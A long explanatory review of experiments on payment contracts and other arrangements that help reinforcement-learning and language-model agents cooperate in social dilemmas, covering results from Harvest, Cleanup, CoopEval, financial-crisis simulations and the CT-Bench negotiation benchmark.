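The experiments tested groups of two, four and eight agents on five tasks. Two are single-move dilemmas, and the other three (Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic task called Emergency Merge) last many steps. The contracts are much simpler than those in the theorem because a fixed template leaves the agents only one number to settle. In Harvest, that number is the fine for picking an apple where few other apples are left.

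For comparison, Christoffersen and colleagues trained selfish agents without contracts, agents that could make gifts, and a single learner that controlled all the agents and maximised their joint reward. Agents with contracts generally collected more total reward than selfish agents or agents with gifts. That fits the proof by Wang and colleagues that gifts can't create a cooperative equilibrium where none exists. But contracts didn't do best in every combination of task and group size, so the theorem about contracts, though it covers "every equilibrium", doesn't guarantee what learning agents will find.

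Contracts are harder to get signed in larger groups, a difficulty the theorem doesn't reflect. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs, and learners occasionally refuse a good one by mistake. Suppose each agent accepts a good contract 95% of the time. With two agents, one proposes the contract and only the other has to accept, so it takes effect 95% of the time. With eight agents, seven have to accept, and if their mistakes are independent, that happens only about 70% of the time.

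### Cleaners and ambulances

In Cleanup and Emergency Merge, somebody has to help at a loss. These two tasks come closest to the dataset example.

The Cleanup contract sets a payment for each piece of waste an agent removes, and the other agents fund it equally. Suppose the time spent removing a piece means the cleaner picks 0.1 fewer apples, while the others together pick 0.5 more. Any payment between 0.1 and 0.5 then makes everyone better off. The range is the same whether one apple picker pays or seven split the payment, provided the seven also share the extra apples equally. Without the payment, a selfish agent leaves the river to pick apples itself, and soon there are few left for anyone. Unlike the learned incentive function, the contract doesn't pay for near misses, because it pays only when waste disappears, which the simulator can check exactly.

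Every agent in Cleanup can do both jobs. They may sign before anyone knows who will end up at the river, which makes a payment for cleaning easier to accept. In Emergency Merge, the roles are known from the start. An ambulance is stuck behind other cars approaching a merge, and each car loses time if it lets the ambulance go ahead. The ambulance loses far more by waiting, but it can't return the favour on the road, so the contract lets it pay the cars instead.

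To see what is at stake, suppose the ambulance gains 60 if three cars make way, and each car loses 2.

| | Ambulance | Each car | Joint reward, compared with nobody yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yields | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The cars yield unpaid | 60 | −2 | 54 |
| The cars yield and get 2.1 each | 53.7 | 0.1 | 54 |
| The cars yield and get 15.5 each | 13.5 | 13.5 | 54 |

Selfish cars won't yield without payment, but they would sign either of the two paid contracts. If the ambulance proposes the contract, theory predicts a deal close to the third row. If a car proposed it and could set a separate payment for each car, it could take almost all of the 54 and leave the other two cars and the ambulance with almost nothing. A template with one common payment would at least force it to treat the cars alike.

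### Later methods

Later research has mostly changed who writes the contract and when. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a principal uses a series of contracts, rather than a single one signed at the start, to guide an agent that acts on its behalf. If either side's behaviour stays fixed, the other faces an ordinary one-player learning problem, so an algorithm can improve the two sides in turn. When the rules of the environment are known, the algorithm finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a T-step task in at most T + 1 rounds.

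The same paper warns that small errors can be devastating, because the principal's payoff can change abruptly. In the dataset deal, B earns 5.9 if it pays A 4.1, but nothing if it offers 3.9, because A then keeps the data. Since a learner never knows A's cost exactly, B would be wise to pay 4.5 or 5. Imprecise learning may therefore leave helpers like A with a little more than the theory predicts.

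In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026), an outsider chooses the contract. This version of Cleanup has five harvesters, and the outsider can recruit up to five cleaners and tax the harvesters to pay them. A contract is admissible only if the harvesters do at least as well as they did without recruits and the cleaners' expected payoff is at least 0. Testing a contract is slow because all the agents have to be trained under it, so a search program uses the results so far to choose which contract to try next.

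The program consistently found workable contracts after testing only 20 per run. The best one recruited all five cleaners and took 4% of the harvesters' reward. A harvester's return rose from 30.27 to 49.96, while a cleaner's was 0.28, barely above the minimum. The harvesters got nearly all of the gain even though none of them proposed the contract, because the outsider maximised the performance of the whole system and had to give the cleaners no more than they would get by refusing.

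Other work also uses gifts but doesn't rely on self-interest to motivate them. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent gives away shares of its reward based on the relationship it infers with each other agent. The transfers still sum to zero. Giving needn't disappear as it did in Harvest, because the inferred relationship determines the shares, but the designer has to want an agent that gives in this way.

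In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang (2026) makes a broader case for building such agents, arguing that realistic mechanisms always leave some welfare loss, which agents can eliminate only by giving weight to each other's welfare. This is consistent with the contract theorem, which assumes a full set of contracts and complete observation, both hardly realistic. Huang concludes that developers should make agents intrinsically prosocial, and that such agents can also do better individually. This recommendation conflicts with Wyse and colleagues' view that an agent should put its user first, at least in deals where concern for the other side would cost the user money.

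## Do language-model agents cooperate when they can write payment contracts?

Learning agents need a lot of practice under contracts imposed on them before they can tell which contracts are worth signing, but a language model can read a contract it has never seen, work out what it would earn under it, and draft a different one.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts that models write for themselves with three other ways to sustain cooperation: repeating the game, showing players each other's records, and offering them a mediator. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Newer models have since superseded all of them, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, was already old when they tested it.

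### Four games and a vote

The models played four social dilemmas.

| Game | Everyone defects | Everyone cooperates | Most a player can gain by defecting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 each | 2 each | 1 |
| Public goods, three players | 1 each | 1.5 each | 0.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 each | 5 each | 1 |
| Trust game | 4 each | 10 each | 10 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so both prices fall to 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put another $4 into a partner's business, which quadruples the money. At the same time, the partner decides whether to share the proceeds equally. A partner who keeps everything gets 20 instead of 10.

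Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. The instructions used neutral labels for the games and actions, though in one sample response Gemini recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs. Every combination of models played every game three times, which produced over 50,000 decisions.

The contract procedure had four steps:

1. Each model drafts a contract that assigns a whole number to each action. A positive number is what the others must pay, in equal parts, to whoever takes that action. A negative number is what that player must pay the others.
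2. The models vote for every draft they approve of. The draft with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random.
3. Each model signs the winning draft or refuses. The contract takes effect only if all of them sign.
4. They play the game, and the software transfers the points.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a draft that assigns 0 to cooperating and −2 to defecting is a fine of 2 for defecting.

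### Which arrangements worked

To combine the four games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that players get 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Evenly mixed models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 0.32 | not tested |
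| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement in place, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, doing so about half the time in three of the games.

Reputation, Hume's solution for the two farmers, did worst. Players met new partners each round and could see what those partners had done recently. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Scores fell when the records also covered the partners' earlier partners. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts may have done better because they spell out the new incentives, whereas a model has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. He also warns that the study compared particular versions of each arrangement.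 The vote may have helped contracts and mediation, and reputation might work better if agents could agree on what counts as good behaviour.

The advantage of contracts over mediation comes almost entirely from the three-player public-goods game, where contracts reach a rescaled payoff of 0.88 and mediation reaches 0.47. In the three two-player games, the two are within 0.05 of each other. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator, and with three players there are more chances for someone not to delegate. Several models also designed worse mediators for the public-goods game.

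### Selection among models

Populations of deployed agents may not stay evenly mixed, because users can switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology in which strategies that do better become more common. They started with equal shares and updated them 1,000 times by the rule

new share ∝ old share × exp(0.1 × payoff),

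where the payoff is what the model earns against the current mix. If one model keeps earning half a point more than another, the ratio of their shares grows by about 5% per step, or roughly 150-fold over 100 steps.

Without any arrangement, selection favours defectors. GPT-4o disappears and the average score falls from 0.07 to 0.02. Under contracts, selection removes models that bargain badly or break terms they have signed, and the average rises to 0.999. The models don't learn in this simulation; only their shares of the population change. The average is therefore near 1 because of which models survive, and GPT-4o would still score only 0.37 among them.

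### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers all four approaches. If every player strictly prefers some outcome of a one-shot game to one of its Nash equilibria, the players can reach that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when they have a mediator or contracts. Repetition also works if another round is likely enough, and so does reputation if the records go back far enough.

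For contracts, the proof uses a simple agreement in which every player who does its part of the better outcome collects M points from each of the others. With n players, player i's payoff from doing its part becomes

original payoff + M(n − 1) − M × (number of others who do their part).

If player i does something else, it loses the M(n − 1) but still owes the last amount. So when M is large enough, each player does best by doing its part, whatever the others do. If they all comply, the payments cancel out. In equilibrium, everyone proposes this contract, votes only for it and signs it. If another contract wins, they reject it and play the original equilibrium.

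The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. Everyone refusing to sign and then defecting is always an equilibrium, because one player's signature has no effect unless all the others sign too. The contract theorem for learning agents was stronger in this respect, but it relied on a single proposer, who could keep the whole surplus.

The theorem also requires every player to prefer the better outcome even without payments. This excludes the dataset example, where A loses 4 by helping, and CT-Bench's asymmetric boards. None of the four games contains such one-sided help either. Players in all four could cooperate without compensation if they could bind their actions, which is why a mediator that moves no money can work almost as well as contracts. The experiment therefore tests payment mainly as a penalty for defecting and hardly at all as compensation for helping.

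### Who gained under the contracts

The models did very differently under contracts when all six were equally common.

| Model | Average score under contracts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 |

Full cooperation gives the players the highest possible total in these games, and contracts only move points between them, so a player can score above 1 only at another player's expense.

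Suppose a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes each player pay the other 5 points for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. If one signs and then defects, the cooperator gets 0 + 5 = 5 and the defector gets 3 − 5 = −2. A self-interested player would not make this mistake, but GPT-4o sometimes did something similar in other parts of the study, where it correctly identified the best action and then randomised to "stay unpredictable". The contract prompt set no limit on payments, so one such mistake could lose a player many points.

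Claude's low score has a different explanation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a weakness that usually matters less once selection has reduced the number of occasional defectors. In the public-goods game it averaged 0.85 ± 0.62 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Given that wide uncertainty, a few very bad deals may account for most of the loss. Claude's average in that game rises to 1.15 among the agents that survive selection.

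### The contracts the models wrote

Tewolde and colleagues checked whether each draft contract would make cooperation an equilibrium, and whether it would make cooperation weakly dominant, meaning never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. In the public-goods game, 94% of drafts made cooperation weakly dominant, compared with 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time by either test, though Claude succeeded 83% of the time.

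The payoffs may explain much of this pattern. A player in the public-goods game gains only half a point by defecting, so even the smallest fine, 1 point, is enough to deter defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a 1-point fine leaves players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so cooperation is an equilibrium but not dominant. Qwen's drafts for that game made cooperation only an equilibrium. In the trust game, the fine must be at least 10 points to stop the partner from keeping everything.

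A well-drafted contract helps everyone who signs it, so the agent that wrote it may gain no more than the others. In the trust game, Claude drafted the best contracts but averaged 8.8 points, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 10.9.

The models vote on the drafts, so one sound draft is often enough. Outside the trust game, at least one contract won every player's approval in roughly 70% to 90% of cases. All players then signed the winning contract in an even higher share of cases.

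Weaker models had trouble with contracts even in the stag hunt, an easier game. Hunting together is already an equilibrium, with a payoff of 5 for each player in this version, so players need some assurance about each other but no fine or payment.

| Arrangement in the stag hunt | All models | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67 | 3.25 | 3.56 |
| Contracts | 4.33 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| Mediation | 4.71 | 4.61 | 4.81 |
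| Repetition | 4.79 | 4.38 | 4.94 |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.93 |

Here contracts did worst of the four approaches and reputation did best, the reverse of their order in the social dilemmas. Contracts barely helped GPT-4o and didn't help Qwen. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models, especially in more complex games.

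All these contracts depend on actions that the software can observe perfectly. Huang tested a harder case, in which players of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt also choose between high and low effort, which nobody else can see. For example, a contract between two software firms could require each to contribute code but couldn't specify how hard to work on it. Contracts written by language models did better than no contract, but much worse than the best possible contract.

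### Earlier experiments

In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) added contracts of this kind to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by prompting a language model. Two agents negotiated in ordinary English, and a judge applied the terms they agreed on. The paper calls its experiments preliminary.

In one task, two agents, Gizmo and Glitch, shared a site with iron and diamonds. Without a deal, each mined what it could, and some of the ore went to the agent that valued it less. *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* includes a transcript of them negotiating a deal in which Gizmo would mine the iron and Glitch the diamonds. Gizmo would earn 48 emeralds from the iron and Glitch 30 from the diamonds, so Gizmo offered to pay Glitch 10, which would have left them with 38 and 40. But Glitch forgot to subtract the 10 from Gizmo's total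 and asked for 14. Gizmo countered with 9, which would have given each 39. Glitch then argued that diamonds take more effort to mine, and they settled on 11. The deal still achieved the highest combined earnings.

The other task was a version of Cleanup in which mushrooms regrow only while a river stays fairly clean. Two contracts led to better results than having no contract. The one that gave each agent a permanent job did better than the one that made them swap jobs regularly, because swapping took time. Agents may therefore sign a contract that helps them both even when a better one is possible.

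In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used simpler contracts, in which the agents mostly chose the size of a penalty. With GPT-4 agents, total rewards tripled in a Prisoner's Dilemma and rose by 40% in a public-goods game. In one public-goods run, however, a single agent refused to contract or contribute and the others copied it, so both contributions and contracts declined. In a 20-round apple-harvesting game, contracts against picking in sparse areas raised total rewards by 33% and made the apples last 18 rounds on average instead of 13.

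Yan and colleagues also ran the harvesting game with only half the agents able to sign contracts. The total was 15% higher than without contracts, compared with 33% when everyone could sign. Agents with contracts did better than those without, which the researchers treat as a possible form of exploitation. The excluded agents noticed that others were gaining apples they hadn't picked, suspected an alliance, and began to take every apple within reach. They did this even when the researchers had told them how the contracts worked.

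The excluded agents may not have lost anything. Yan and colleagues report an advantage of 1.43 apples per game, or 28.6%. These figures fit the published total best if 1.43 is the gap between the two pairs of agents. Each excluded agent would then have collected about 2.6 apples, the same as when nobody had contracts. This reading is tentative because there were only five runs.

GPT-4 also repeatedly proposed or accepted limits on picking nearby apples, then broke those limits and paid the penalty. GPT-3 and Claude 2 refused contracts more often and rarely incurred such penalties. The agents did worse when they could choose whom to contract with and for how long than when they had a fixed template. All these models are long out of date, but the stag hunt results suggest that weaker models still struggled with complicated contracts two years later.

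### Paid and unpaid commitments in financial crises

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested newer models in simulated financial crises. In a bank run, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. Each early withdrawal can force the bank to sell assets at a discount, which weakens it for the other depositors. In debt rollover, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans or demand repayment. In crowdfunding, 15 investors decide whether to pledge money to a project that needs 14 pledges to launch.

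Each simulation used one model for all roles, so the study doesn't show how different models would deal with each other. The seven models included Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic has since replaced with Sonnet 5.5. Each model had five attempts at every combination of crisis and arrangement:

- **Paid commitments:** the bank, borrower or founder offers individual participants money to stay in. Those who accept can't leave early.
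- **Unpaid agreements:** the same central player asks for commitments without paying, and signatories can leave after one round's notice.
- **Coalitions:** participants organise themselves, see each other's positions and commit without pay. They must also give notice before leaving.

The table shows how often the bank survived, the borrower repaid everyone or the project launched.

| Arrangement | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
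|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid commitments | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid agreements | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalitions | 74% | 57% | 86% |

Paid commitments helped in all three crises, but they never produced the highest average welfare, which Fu and colleagues measure by the players' total payoff. Unpaid agreements did best in debt rollover, and coalitions did best in the other two crises. With paid commitments, participants' average payoff rose from 0.40 to 0.69 on a normalised scale, while the payoff of the central player, who paid them, stayed at about 0.35.

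The bank's promises counted as debts and brought it closer to insolvency, so it made few of them. On average, depositors committed 8.9 units under paid offers, 10.2 under unpaid agreements and 11.9 in coalitions. Early commitments seem to have mattered most because they reassured everyone else. 82% of simulations succeeded when participants had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. This is only a correlation, and groups that were already confident may have committed earlier.

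The result is weaker evidence against side payments than it looks. A bank run resembles the stag hunt because a depositor who expects the others to stay earns 11.4% by staying too. Depositors therefore need reassurance more than compensation. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that promises can provide this reassurance for free if they pay out only when others misbehave. The bank's promises instead came due only if the bank survived. The three arrangements also differed in what participants could see and whether they could leave, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment.

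With Claude Sonnet in every role, the crowdfunding project launched in all five attempts with paid commitments and in none under any other arrangement. Total welfare still fell from 0.63 to 0.59, partly because investors whose project fails to launch get their money back with interest.

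## Do contracts help language-model agents that depend on each other unequally?

In nearly all the games in the previous section, every player gains from cooperation even without compensation, but this is not true of half the boards in CT-Bench. On those boards, P-Red can cross alone for 70 points, P-Blue scores nothing without P-Red's chips, and P-Red loses 5 points for each tile it covers. Wyse and colleagues used them to test whether language models can write a contract that makes helping P-Blue worthwhile for P-Red.

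### Eighty boards and three kinds of contract

The board has 3,432 possible layouts. Wyse and colleagues sorted them by who needs whom and drew 80 at random:

- 20 independent boards, on which each player can cross alone;
- 20 mutually dependent boards, on which each player needs exactly two chips from the other;
- 40 asymmetric boards, on which only P-Blue needs help.

Six models played, each against a copy of itself: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B. Their instructions were to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit. The software also gave each player its own best route and the other player's, so that the test would measure bargaining rather than pathfinding.

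In the main version, players can promise to cover each other's tiles and can break those promises when the other player arrives at the tile. Before anyone moves, they may also have up to eight turns to negotiate one of three types of contract.

- **Coded coverage** fixes who pays for which tile. A judge model, Qwen3-235B, turns the conversation into a structured list, and both players must approve it. The software then transfers each chip when the player steps onto the tile. A player that can't provide a chip it owes scores 0.
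- **Natural-language coverage** starts with the same conversation, but nobody turns it into a list. The judge rereads the whole exchange at each move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
- **Point transfers** make each player pay the other between 0 and 20 points on reaching the goal. The players still have to arrange coverage of individual tiles during the game, with promises they can break.

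The two coverage contracts bind the players' actions, while a point transfer binds only the payment and depends on the players responding to it.

### The overall results

Joint reward in this table is a share of the 140 points that two players can earn together, averaged over all models and boards. "Both gain" is the share of games on asymmetric boards in which both players score more than they could alone. The last two columns come from the version in which players swap chips directly.

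| Contract | Joint reward | Both gain | Joint reward, chip trading | Both gain, chip trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0% | 0.81 | 20% |
| Point transfers | 0.78 | 10% | 0.82 | 26% |
| Coded coverage | 0.89 | 6% | 0.84 | 17% |
| Natural-language coverage | 0.75 | 9% | 0.73 | 13% |

The score of 0.77 without a contract is less impressive than it looks, because players could average up to 0.5 without ever helping each other. Both would cross on the independent boards, and P-Red would cross on the asymmetric ones. Scores ranged from 0.52 for Qwen3-30B to 0.97 for Maverick. With Qwen3-30B, both players finished on 26% of boards, close to the quarter of boards that require no help.

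Coded coverage raised the average to 0.89. The improvement came from three models that had cooperated poorly before. Qwen3-30B rose from 0.52 to 0.82, Qwen3-235B from 0.66 to 0.90, and GPT-4.1 from 0.72 to 0.88. The other three models hardly changed.

The "both gain" figures are too close together to rank the contracts. The margins of error in the main version are 3 or 4 percentage points, so 10%, 9% and 6% could easily come out in another order. The figures show only that each contract occasionally produced a deal that benefited both sides, and that promises alone never did.

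In the chip-trading version, the rise from 20% to 26% with point transfers comes from one model, Scout, which went from 15% to 47%. The average of the other five stayed at 21%.

### Who gained on the asymmetric boards

Without a contract, Maverick's players both finished on 95% of all boards. Its P-Red usually helped P-Blue across but ended no better off for it. In the chip-trading version, despite being told to be selfish, the two Llama models also accepted or proposed far more trades that brought them nothing than the other models did. Their high joint reward therefore seems to come more from leftover helpfulness than from successful bargaining.

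Coded coverage raised P-Blue's average reward on asymmetric boards by 68% compared with no contract, but did not significantly change P-Red's.

The contracts' terms explain much of this. In 49% of coded contracts on asymmetric boards, both players agreed to cover the same number of tiles. Suppose each covers one tile for the other and both cross in six moves. Each uses six chips, as it would if it crossed alone, and finishes with 70 points. P-Blue gains 70 points from the contract and P-Red gains none. The outside-option principle predicts this division, but the models seem to have reached it by splitting tiles evenly rather than by working out what P-Red could earn alone.

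With a coverage contract, P-Red can score above 70 only if P-Blue covers more tiles than P-Red does. P-Red therefore has to give up the route it could complete alone, find one with more blue tiles, and negotiate for P-Blue to cover them. Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models couldn't reason about the contract and the new route together. The prompt may have made this harder by showing P-Red a route on which it needed nothing from P-Blue.

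Chip trading removes the difficulty because P-Red can ask for two blue chips in return for one red and keep to its route. This is probably why both players gained in 20% of those games even without a contract.

### How the models bargained over points

A small transfer of points should solve the problem on the asymmetric boards. If P-Blue needs one tile, 6 points are enough. If the players also exchange chips or tiles one for one, P-Red loses nothing by helping, so one point is enough.

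Most models signed readily, accepting 92% of point contracts, and GPT-4.1 accepted all of them. This is a bad sign because a quarter of the boards are independent. On those boards, a point contract can only move points from one player to the other, so a selfish player should refuse any contract that makes it lose points overall.

In 39% of cases on asymmetric boards, the contract promised points to only one player. For the two Qwen models, the figure was 74%. Wyse and colleagues call these contracts "winner takes all", but the name is a little misleading here because, in theory, P-Blue should pay P-Red and receive no payment in return.

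In one such negotiation, two copies of GPT-4.1 played on a board where P-Blue needed a single red chip. P-Red opened by asking for 20 points and offering none. P-Blue offered 5, and P-Red came down to 18. P-Blue then asked for 15 but added that it would accept 18 if P-Red refused. This gave P-Red a reason to refuse, and it did. If the players carried out the deal, P-Red would finish with 83 points and P-Blue with 57, both well above what they would score playing alone.

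When P-Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer on an asymmetric board, it secured an average of 7.4 net points (the points it would receive when P-Blue finished minus those it would pay when it finished itself). That is enough to cover one tile but not two. Players who threatened the other player with the deadline averaged 1.3 net points on mutually dependent boards, but on asymmetric boards they typically promised more than they received. These are averages over the negotiations in which another model identified each tactic, so they don't prove that the tactic caused the result. For example, a P-Red that notices its advantage may be more likely both to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and to get good terms.

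In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Wyse and colleagues hid each player's position, chips and best route from the other during the negotiation. P-Red secured 12.9 net points when the players could see this information and 5.1 when they couldn't. They conclude that P-Red used the information to judge how much it could demand for its advantage. P-Blue could also see how little it had to offer, so some of the difference may come from P-Blue giving in sooner.

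Other models have been worse at using a strong position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models negotiate prices where one side had better alternatives or less time pressure. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak. CT-Bench makes the imbalance easier to notice because the prompt lists the chips each player needs for its route.

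### Payments that ran the wrong way

Some of the contracts failed because P-Red promised too much. The models often wrote contracts in which both players paid, but a payment from P-Red to P-Blue serves no purpose on an asymmetric board, because P-Red will finish anyway.

In one sample offer, a player that says it can finish alone asks for 5 points if the other finishes and promises 2 in return, describing this as compensation for the risk of helping. The player would give up a chip worth 5 points for a net payment of 3, leaving it with 68 points instead of 70. In another negotiation on an asymmetric board, Haiku first demanded 18 points, then made small concessions until the players settled on payments of 10 and 13. The net payment is again 3 points, so regardless of which player received it, P-Red would have done better without the deal unless P-Blue also covered a tile for it.

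Haiku argued from fairness most often, in 74% of its negotiations, against 39% for the other models. On a mutually dependent board, it is sensible for each player to pay the other 10 points for help in finishing, and the payments cancel out. On an asymmetric board, P-Red gives up its advantage by agreeing to the same equal terms.

P-Blue would still finish under such contracts. Once P-Red has signed, it owes its own payment whatever it does, so its best move is to spend 5 points on a tile and collect the 13. Misdirected payments can therefore explain why P-Red so rarely gained, but not why P-Blue so often failed to finish.

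### Signed contracts that changed nothing

GPT-4.1's results fit the theory least well. It signed a point contract in every game, and its P-Red negotiated an average of 12.9 net points on asymmetric boards. That payment went in the right direction and would more than cover two tiles. But the two players never both came out ahead in 200 games on asymmetric boards.

On mutually dependent boards, GPT-4.1 scored 64 out of a possible 70 points per player with point contracts. If it also crossed every independent board in six moves, its overall joint reward of 0.73 implies an average of 0.50 on the asymmetric boards. A pair scores 0.50 when P-Red crosses alone and P-Blue doesn't finish. This suggests that P-Blue almost never got the help for which it had promised about 13 points, and that P-Red passed up those points when it could have earned them by giving up 5 or 10.

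The same calculation for coded coverage gives about 0.81 on the asymmetric boards, which means P-Blue finished in roughly three games out of five. The boards, the model and the selfish instructions were the same. But under a coded contract, the players agree on the tiles during negotiation, and the software carries out the agreement. Under a point contract, P-Blue still has to ask for the right tile at the right time, and P-Red has to remember that a 5-point chip will bring in a larger payment later.

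Models can take a contract's reward into account when deciding whether to cooperate. In one sample response from the chip-trading version, a player agrees to swap two red chips for two blue ones because it loses nothing by the swap and the contract will give it 2 points if the other player finishes. GPT-4.1 evidently didn't reason this way often enough. The instruction to ignore the other player unless cooperation was strictly beneficial may have contributed, if P-Red judged each request by itself without considering the contract.

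Games between different models gave similar results. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku and with Qwen3-30B on the mutually dependent boards. Without a contract, Qwen3-30B, playing as P-Red, exploited GPT-4.1. It kept 6 of its 102 promises and scored 51.5 on average, while GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. Point transfers raised GPT-4.1's average only to 3.9. With coded coverage, where software delivered the chips, both models did better than without a contract, with GPT-4.1 scoring 48.5 and Qwen3-30B 65.2.

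The pattern is similar at the bottleneck tiles next to the goal, where one player may no longer need the other. Refusals there fell from 30% to 21% with point contracts. Any payment above 5 points should have made refusing unprofitable, so either the payments were too small or many players refused against their own interest.

Small payments can still affect models of this generation. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, where sending information was free, the designers added a bonus of $1,000 for every piece of information an agent sent, a tenth of what a completed task earned. Output rose by 190.7% with o3 and by 74.5% with GPT-5-mini. But agents didn't have to negotiate that bonus, and they earned it for sending alone. In CT-Bench, the payment arrives at the end of the game, and only if the other player makes several more moves without a mistake. Models that respond to a reward for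 their next action may lose track of a reward that comes later.

Yadav and colleagues also show why it helps to separate unwillingness from inability. When software answered every request, o3 came close to the best possible output, but GPT-4.1-mini reached only 14% of it. A bonus can help a model like o3 a lot, but it can do little for one like GPT-4.1-mini. CT-Bench's coded contracts help with both problems at once, which makes them effective, but it is then hard to tell which problem they solved.

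### Code compared with plain language

Natural-language coverage did worse than coded coverage and, on average, slightly worse than no contract. It did the most harm on mutually dependent boards, where both players finished in 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with coded coverage.

The judge approved 1,155 moves and was wrong about three of them, each time confusing a tile with a nearby one, so its reading of the contracts was not an obvious cause of the problem. This count covers only approved moves, so it doesn't show how often the judge failed to approve moves that it should have.

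Both kinds of contract also covered about the same number of tiles, roughly 2.6 of the four that the two players together needed per game. The players had to arrange the rest during the game. They proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4 with coded contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with natural-language contracts. When a model declined to trade, it cited the existing contract as a reason in 94% of cases under natural language and 74% under code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language agreement and stopped looking for the chips they still lacked.

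The chip-trading version showed the same pattern. On mutually dependent boards, joint reward was 0.93 without a contract and 0.64 with a natural-language one, and the players traded much less than they did with coded contracts.

Whether such a contract helps depends on how reliable the players were to begin with. The table gives average scores per player on mutually dependent boards, where a pair can average at most 70.

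| Model, playing a copy of itself | No contract | Point transfers | Natural language | Coded coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 39.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 | 64.0 | 46.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

Haiku broke only 1% of its promises without a contract and had nothing to gain from one. A partial agreement in plain language stopped it from making the informal arrangements that had worked perfectly. Qwen3-30B broke 94% of its promises, so even a partial agreement helped it greatly. So contracts can do harm by crowding out informal arrangements, but only to players who would otherwise have traded successfully. Crowding out can't explain GPT-4.1's failure on the asymmetric boards, because P-Blue rarely finished there even without a contract.

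Coded and natural-language coverage differ in more than whether the contract is written in code or language. Under coded coverage, both players see a finished list and must approve it, which gives them a chance to notice a missing tile, whereas under natural-language coverage they can only reread the conversation. Showing players a plain-English summary with the missing tiles marked might remove much of the difference.

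That conversation could be confusing. In one printed negotiation on a mutually dependent board, P-Red offered to cover tiles of the wrong colour. P-Blue caught the mistake and correctly counted that it was two red chips short, but then said it needed nothing from P-Red and could reach the goal without trading. They agreed on six specific tiles after two more rounds of corrections.

### What one set of games can't settle

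Five of the six models played each board only once with each type of contract. Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, 1,600 games in all, and the ranking of the contracts stayed the same. But with natural-language contracts, the share of boards on which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points between the single run and the five runs, so smaller differences between contracts for the other models may be noise.

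P-Red was always the independent player and also opened every negotiation. In point contracts it secured about 60% of the promised points even on boards where the players were equally strong, so part of its apparent bargaining power on the asymmetric boards may come from speaking first. The games between different models used only mutually dependent boards, so they didn't test what happens when a capable model holds the stronger position against a weak one, which is where one would expect exploitation. Since no game affected later ones, P-Red had no reputation to protect and P-Blue couldn't reward it later.

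The most serious limitation is the models, since all six date from 2025 and several were small even then. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. The weakest group accepted deals that lost them money in 19.2% of negotiations, while the mid-tier and flagship models did so in at most 0.6%. Contracts like Haiku's, with 10 points one way and 13 the other, may disappear with better models.

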